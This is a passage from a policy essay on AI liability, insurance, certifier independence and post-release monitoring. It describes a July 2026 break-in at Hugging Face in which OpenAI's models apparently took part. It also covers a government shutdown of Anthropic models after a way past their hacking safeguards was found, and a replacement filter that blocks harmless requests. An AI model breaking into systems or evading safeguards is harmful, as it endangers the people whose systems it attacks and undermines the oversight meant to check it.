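A legislature could also require developers to carry liability insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Because insurers pay for accidents, they have a reason to charge careless companies more. If an insurer covered the full $1 trillion and could see whether the developer had taken the precaution, it could cut the premium by $500 million for taking it, and the developer would then be willing to spend the $200 million that the precaution costs.

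However, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance requirements tend to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but weaken them when insurers cannot. If insurers cannot observe care, the premium is the same for everyone and the company has no money of its own at stake. Shavell also warns that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when its benefits exceed its risks. A university laboratory might be unable to afford a policy that OpenAI could buy easily.

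Insurers don't sell enough cover for the largest risks. The precaution would be financially worthwhile only if the developer and its insurer together had about $400 billion at stake. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had well under $1 trillion in capital to cover disasters of all kinds. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Cutting the chance of a $300 million claim by 0.05 percentage points reduces the expected payout by $150,000.

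Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks altogether. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The same month, Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised underwriters to consider special AI terms because so many state bills would create new rights to sue.

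The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, such as a clinic that offers the medical chatbot. They don't prove that AI is especially dangerous. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and they worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Munich Re and some newer firms do sell AI policies, so a market exists for risks they can measure. An insurance requirement could use that market to make chatbot companies more careful, but a $400 billion requirement would in effect ban frontier development.

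### Earlier limits on liability

Legislatures have limited companies' liability for dangerous products before, and a few of these experiments offer evidence about what happens to safety.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. The operator of each nuclear site must buy all the private insurance available, which has been $500 million since 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's commercial reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing and Congress decides what to do.

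The worst American accident under the Act, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. The clean-up cost around $1 billion and the owner lost a nearly new reactor, so the owner had plenty of reason to prevent another accident even without lawsuits. The shared pool also gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. After the accident, the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants.

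American reactors have a good safety record under the liability cap, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every one of them. We therefore can't tell how operators would have behaved with limited liability and no regulator, which is closer to what some AI safe harbours would create. Reactor operators also risk losing an expensive reactor in an accident, and an AI company whose model helps a terrorist would not face that kind of loss. A similar insurance pool could still be useful for AI, because five frontier developers that had to pay for one another's disasters might insist on higher standards.

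Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had led several companies to stop production and caused shortages. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first apply to a federal fund financed by a tax on each dose. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If they reject the fund's decision, they can still sue, but a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars them from arguing that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

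Supply recovered, and in the 1990s manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that had fewer side effects. So companies kept improving a product after Congress reduced the threat of lawsuits. But the FDA has to approve every new vaccine, and doctors can report suspected injuries to a national monitoring system. The programme is some evidence that a fund can pay victims while limited liability keeps useful products on sale. It is weak evidence on whether an AI company without a regulator would stay careful. AI developers have also not been leaving the market for fear of lawsuits.

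Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity safe harbour resembles the AI proposals more closely. It gives a business that suffers a data breach an affirmative defence against tort claims over poor security. To qualify, the business must have had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. No outside body has to certify the programme, so the business must prove in court that it complied. Ohio's AI bill, by contrast, would give verified companies a presumption that is very hard to overcome.

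Utah, Iowa and other states passed similar laws, which shows that legislators and businesses liked the idea. There is little evidence on whether Ohio businesses improved their security or suffered fewer breaches. Even if they did, the finding would apply best to AI risks that already have detailed standards. A small firm can follow a mature security framework, but a frontier developer has no equivalent list of measures that would make its model safe.

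The best evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from medicine. American states used to judge doctors by local custom, and many later switched to a national standard. The switch raised the legal standard where local care had been worse than the national average and lowered it where local care had been more thorough. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena compared hospital records before and after these changes in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016). Quality appeared to improve where the standard rose, but they found no sign that it deteriorated where the standard fell or where states capped damages for pain and suffering.

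The study suggests that the standard the law sets may matter more than the size of the damages. This strengthens the case for a safe harbour tied to a demanding standard, since developers might raise their practice to meet it. It also suggests that a weak standard would achieve little. But doctors train for years, need a licence and usually see the patients they harm. An AI company under pressure to release before its rivals might respond differently to weaker liability.

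Other medical studies have mixed results. In the American military health system, active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for negligent care, while their families can. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) found that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable hospital injuries generally rose in five states after they capped damages in the early 2000s. The evidence suggests that liability has some deterrent effect in medicine, but the effect is too inconsistent to use as an estimate for AI.

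### What victims can claim now

The Trump administration relies heavily on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). However, it is often uncertain whether they are liable. There are few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how it shares responsibility with the business that uses its model (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that the victim might still have nobody to sue (Stanciuc 2026).

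The most developed American cases concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including a product liability claim, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. That ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before the court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

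In 2025 people filed seven more lawsuits in California state courts alleging that OpenAI had caused or contributed to users' suicides, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, noted that December that no court had yet ruled on liability in the chatbot litigation. A company can respond to such suits before any verdict, because legal costs and bad publicity begin at once. But other developers can't learn from a settlement what reasonable care requires, and safe harbours are supposed to remove that uncertainty.

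In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove. A person claiming that an AI company was at fault could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If they showed that the company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The company could have rebutted that presumption.

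The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, argues in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that the withdrawal is a mistake. He says victims without access to logs and training records will struggle to prove their cases, and large developers will use contracts to push liability onto smaller European firms.

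The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It keeps the EU's strict liability for defective products and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or its role in the injury was likely.

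This could help the man whose chatbot missed his heart attack, because he could demand the company's test results. The company might still argue that its chatbot gave him information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The rejected job applicant gets less help, since the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. Hacker (2023) points out in *The European AI Liability Directives* that the abandoned proposal could have helped with claims over fundamental rights.

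Hacker would separate systems that should never hurt anyone, such as medical AI, from systems that unavoidably reject some people, such as credit scoring. Truly strict liability would apply to high-risk systems of the first kind, and only rebuttable presumptions of a defect and of causation would apply to those of the second. He would also create safe harbours with numerical conditions wherever possible. Under the directive as adopted, breaking safety rules can count against a manufacturer, but meeting them does not by itself protect it, which is almost the reverse of Ohio's safe harbour.

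Several bills in Congress would strengthen American liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create federal claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Individuals as well as government lawyers could sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Their bill would cover developers that fail to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities.

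Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts would go further. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would hold developers responsible for harm done by their AI agents even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). If an agent broke into a company's server, the company would not need to find out which safety test the developer had skipped. The draft might not help the man with the heart attack, because his chatbot gave advice and did not act as an agent.

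Stricter liability of this kind would also make a safe harbour more valuable to developers. Developers that now expect to win most cases have little reason to meet a demanding standard in exchange for protection, but under the CLAIM Act they would owe damages even when they had been careful. A legislature could then attract companies to such a standard by offering only a limited reduction in that liability. The offer would still be worth very little for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, since the CLAIM Act would make damages easier to win without giving the developer any more money to pay them.

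## Can private certifiers be trusted?

When a legislature weakens the threat of lawsuits against companies that get certified, it relies on certifiers to keep those companies careful. Approval and monitoring schemes also use outside testers, such as Europe's notified bodies and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. In most of these schemes the company chooses and pays its tester, so a tester that refuses to pass a client may lose that client's business.

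### Why a paying client may get an easy pass

Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 a year from the maker of a medical chatbot and expects to keep the contract for five years. This year the chatbot should fail. If the certifier fails it, the company may go elsewhere, which would cost the certifier $1 million. If the certifier passes it, there is a 5% chance that the regulator will find out and revoke a licence worth $10 million. The expected penalty is only $500,000, so the certifier is better off passing the chatbot. If the regulator repeated enough tests to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected penalty would be $2 million and the certifier would do better to fail the chatbot.

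Standards can also fall without anyone lying. Companies can hire the certifier that requires the fewest tests, and stricter ones then have to relax or lose business. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by revoking lenient regulators' licences. That works only if officials can tell a lenient certifier from one whose clients happen to make safe products.

Reputation should limit lenient certification, because a hospital has no reason to pay more for a chatbot with a worthless certificate. But under a safe harbour like Ohio's, much of a certificate's value is the legal protection. A court would have to give a company the same protection whether its verifier was lenient or strict, as long as the verifier was licensed.

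### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. Until the experiment, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false readings. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

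Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
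- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

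Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not been told to expect checks. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. About 44% of the true readings were over the limit, so auditors were passing roughly two in three violations.

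Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and auditors passed roughly one violation in seven. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for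 extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Better audits of AI companies may also change little unless somebody is likely to act on the results.

A few very dirty plants under the old rules made the average effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, but the pollution auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software to pick the auditors, and plants now pay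 a fixed price.

American AI laws mostly rely on the same safeguards that Gujarat had when its audits were failing, such as rules about who may audit and the threat of removal. Illinois also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which resembles part of Gujarat's fixed payment. But California and Illinois both let the company choose and pay its auditor, and neither state requires random back-checks or rewards accuracy.

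Parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy for AI. Back-checks suit chimneys because two teams that measure the same one should get similar numbers, but honest experts may disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Back-checks of AI audits would therefore work better for repeatable tests, such as how often a chatbot recognises a heart attack. Random assignment also needs a pool of capable auditors, and an auditor that has to learn how a frontier developer works may need to stay for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits.

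### Boeing and the breast implants

The same conflict can arise when a company's own staff do the certifying. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, overseen by fewer than 50 FAA staff. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and the FAA left much of the safety assessment to the company. In 2019 an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had assessed it properly.

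In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of such employees at Boeing, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. False sensor readings later triggered MCAS on both flights that crashed. Congress has since given the FAA more control over who may represent it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with these representatives' work.

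The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived the outside certifier it had hired, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. TÜV checked the company's quality system and design documents. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV never tested the implants or examined the purchase records, which might have revealed the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

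TÜV could follow the procedure and still certify a dangerous product, because the procedure relied on documents and visits that PIP could prepare for. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence of a problem. EU medical device rules now require notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. An AI auditor that reads only a developer's own safety documents could be fooled in the same way.

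### AI auditors in 2026

AI auditing hardly exists yet as a profession. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly's privacy committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups often oppose audit requirements, so they have an interest in saying this, but Khan, who has no such interest, also finds no real pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI. Legislators have often dropped compulsory audits, as California's did when they removed them from an earlier draft of SB 53.

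Businesses can already hire private firms to test their AI systems or check how they manage them, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. A few non-profits and specialist firms, such as METR and Irregular, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do most of the outside work on frontier models. Even a capable assessor may depend on the developer. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The free access doesn't show that METR was biased, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence were quite critical. But an assessor that cannot afford such work without the developer's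 help may be unable to investigate a developer that refuses to provide it.

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, tries to build a profession of AI auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model could help make a weapon might not count as such an audit.

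To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, qualifications and methods. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the state must publish a warning that registration is not an endorsement. The register will show who the auditors are and how they work, but not how good they are. The Act does require auditors to use competent staff, follow recognised standards where these exist and keep their evidence for 10 years.

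Each audit report must describe the faults found, possible remedies, and anything the auditor could not examine. The auditor gives the report to the client, and the Act doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. Members of the public, including the auditor's employees, can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

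Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws are a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. The timing will be awkward, though, because Illinois's audit requirement starts a year before California's register has to open.

### Comparing the safeguards

A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further than either state. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. It would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors mainly check compliance. The table compares these schemes with Anthropic's proposal, drawing partly on the Assembly committee's account:

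| Scheme | Who pays the auditor | What the auditor can see | Limits on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | The client, at a reasonable rate | No right of access, but the report must disclose gaps | No job talks with the client during the audit; no staff who worked for the client on the same subject in the past 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | The client; the fee may not depend on the result | Unredacted documents, perhaps only on site | No financial interest in each other; the report must disclose staff conflicts |
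| Federal draft | The developer hires the IVO | Unredacted material, staff and records | A federal centre would write the rules |
| Anthropic's framework | Possibly the government or a pooled fund | The unredacted risk report and the most capable models | No financial interest in the developer and no major personal conflicts |

Pooled funding most closely matches Gujarat's central payment, but it would not be enough by itself. If the developer still chose the evaluator, the evaluator would want to please the developer to get the next contract. The government would also have to choose the evaluator, or at least prevent the developer from dismissing the evaluator.

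The federal draft would let the government revoke an IVO's licence, and California can remove an auditor from its register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Removal is a strong threat when a regulator has other auditors to turn to. Officials might hesitate to remove one of only two qualified firms, especially in a scheme like Ohio's, where other companies' legal protection would depend on that firm's licence.

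A *cooling-off period* limits moves between auditors and their clients. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped this. An auditor may now start negotiating for a job with the client the day after finishing the audit. An auditor hoping for a well-paid job could soften a report, even if nobody mentions the job during the audit. However, few people understand frontier models, and some of them may refuse to become auditors if a cooling-off period closes off their next job. California must also write rules for IVOs under SB 813, and these could still be stricter, since the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says they must keep IVOs independent of the companies they assess.

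Access to unredacted material matters because a developer could otherwise remove evidence that would make it fail the evaluation. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish criticism as long as they protected confidential information, which would remove the kind of veto that Anthropic had over METR's review.

Legislators could also make certifiers liable for negligently approving dangerous products. Under AB 1405, a dishonest auditor risks removal and referral to the attorney general, but the bill doesn't give injured people a specific right to sue the auditor. The PIP victims' claims against TÜV had mixed results. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Liability could work for a medical chatbot that injures a few hundred people. But it would hardly deter a small non-profit from wrongly clearing a model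 that caused a catastrophe, because the non-profit would be even less able than the developer to pay damages. Liability might also drive careful auditors out of the field, so a legislature might need to cap damages and require insurance.

### Would government testers do better?

Supporters of private verification reply that government agencies have the same problems. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself. Khan writes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, cannot match the pay at AI companies but would have to recruit from them, because hardly anyone else has the skills. Its staff may want to go back, which gives them a reason not to offend the companies. If CAISI designs its tests with the developers, as OpenAI proposes, the industry can influence what counts as dangerous. The White House's request for informal reports from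 the centre showed that political pressure is another risk.

But Khan argues that for frontier models, a government assessor could be faster to set up and more independent. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products for them to examine themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could also use classified information about weapons and would not depend on developers for fees. An earlier House proposal implied a budget of about $100 million a year, though experts might still be scarce even with that funding.

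There are far too many medical chatbots and hiring programs for a small agency to test. Private firms could do most of the testing, with officials assigning them to clients and repeating a sample of the tests. The government would need far fewer experts than if it tested everything, but it would still need some, because it could not tell whether a firm had done a test properly unless it was able to repeat it.

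### Evidence that private verification works

Researchers could run a version of the Gujarat experiment on AI products by letting one group of companies choose their auditors, assigning auditors at random to another group, and sending a separate team to repeat some of the tests in both groups. If auditors wrongly passed 29% of products in the first group and 5% in the second, about 40 audits in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. There are enough chatbots and hiring tools for such a trial, but too few frontier developers. For frontier models, researchers could plant dangers and test whether private auditors and government examiners find them.

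The auditors' records would also help. An auditor that has never failed a client may have unusually good clients or be unusually lenient, and back-checks could show which. Researchers would also need to know whether companies fixed the faults that auditors found, and whether verified products later hurt fewer people than similar unverified ones. Careful companies may be more likely to volunteer for audits, so a simple comparison would make audits look more effective than they are. A state could avoid this by phasing in compulsory audits in random order and comparing companies audited early with those still waiting.

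## Can harm be noticed and stopped after release?

Some dangerous systems will pass tests and audits, so governments need a way to deal with them after release. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the right system and stop it. In June 2026 the US government got two frontier models taken offline worldwide within days of their release. It could not have done this if their weights had been public.

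### How the loss grows

Suppose the medical chatbot injures two people a day. It takes 30 days for anyone to notice that injuries are rising, 10 more to trace them to the chatbot, and 5 to take it offline. A simple model gives the total:

loss = harm per day × (days to notice + days to trace + days to stop)

In this example, the chatbot causes two injuries a day for 45 days, or 90 in total. Noticing the problem in 10 days instead of 30 would prevent 40 of them, while taking the chatbot offline in one day instead of five would prevent only eight. With these figures, a government should first improve how it collects complaints and medical records.

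Stopping a model quickly matters more when the harm spreads. If criminals share a way to misuse a model and the number of attacks per day doubles daily, starting with one, there will be 1,023 attacks in ten days. Stopping the model one day earlier prevents 512 of them.

The model doesn't fit a single irreversible event. Suppose that on each day an AI system is available, there is a 0.1% chance that someone uses it to start a pandemic. Over 45 days, the chance is about 4.4%. If somebody discovers the danger and the system goes offline after three days, the chance is only 0.3%. But if the first sign of danger is the pandemic itself, withdrawing the system can prevent only a second one. Monitoring can therefore prevent a catastrophe only if people look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the authorities are allowed to act on what they find before anyone gets hurt.

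### Harm that nobody notices or can trace

Some victims never learn that a system has harmed them. Suppose hiring software gets 10% of younger applicants an interview but only 8% of equally qualified older ones. A rejected older applicant can't tell whether age was a factor, because most younger applicants get rejected too. An employer would have to compare about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 100 older people apply each month, that takes 32 months. The software's maker could collect the same number in about ten days if it had data from 100 such employers. This is a good reason to require the maker to look for bias, as the EU's AI Act will from December 2027.

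Tracing harm to its source can be hard even when the harm is obvious. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), Hugging Face detected a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 and began containing it before learning who was responsible. OpenAI could identify its own models, but a criminal who had used a downloaded model would have had no reason to come forward.

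Good records make harm easier to trace. Anthropic requires customer data from its Claude Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts to get past the safeguards. Some customers dislike this on privacy grounds. If the records are deleted after 30 days, they won't help with harm that takes two months to notice.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards without finding a method that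 got past them across a wide range of hacking tasks.

On Thursday Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. An order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

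Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

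The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give evidence for this or explain how the services would use them.

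The Act probably does not reach this far. Users of a hosted model send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival might use a model's answers to train a copy of it (*distillation*). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. There would have been little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered remote access.

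Customers had no warning. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If the medical chatbot had run on Fable 5, patients would have lost access to it on Friday night unless its maker had another model ready. CEPA also argues that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems against attack. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. It told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

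Anthropic obeyed the order but called it disproportionate. It argued that Amazon had uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day and trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

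On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to an approved list of organisations. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

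In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The promises bind only Anthropic, so other developers still don't know what would get their models shut down.

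### Emergency or arbitrary power?

The system worked quickly by the standard of the simple model. Amazon reported the weakness two days after release, everyone knew which AI model had it, and that AI model was offline a day later. It is much less clear how much harm this prevented.

The administration's case rests on urgency. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method, but it could not find out what evidence they had. If they were right, a week of hearings would have given that group another week with the model. Even thezvi, whose post *The Once And Future Fable #3* is scathing about the government's case, agrees that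 the White House needs the power to demand that a model go offline and should get some deference when it claims an emergency.

The Cato Institute objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)). He said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. But Lutnick's letter did not describe any such assessment, so Anthropic could not answer it point by point.

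The government also had trouble explaining why it had acted against only one company. An official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, however, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If those results are right, the reported ability was still available in other models after the shutdown. On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick whether he had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026)).

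Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so some observers suspected the government of retaliating. A published standard would have helped protect the company from retaliation and the government from that suspicion.

Urgency is a reasonable defence of what the government did on the first night, but a poor one for the next two and a half weeks, when officials had time to publish their reasons, test other models and listen to customers. In August five senators warned that such unpredictable decisions encourage customers to switch to Chinese models with public weights, which the US government can't turn off.

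### When nobody can recall the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see how people use these copies, which makes harm harder to notice and trace, and can't switch them off. The developer can remove its own download page, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model, but existing copies still work. The "days to stop" in the simple model may then have no limit.

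Developers therefore have to take their main precautions before they publish the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made available through its apps on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. These are the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

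| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

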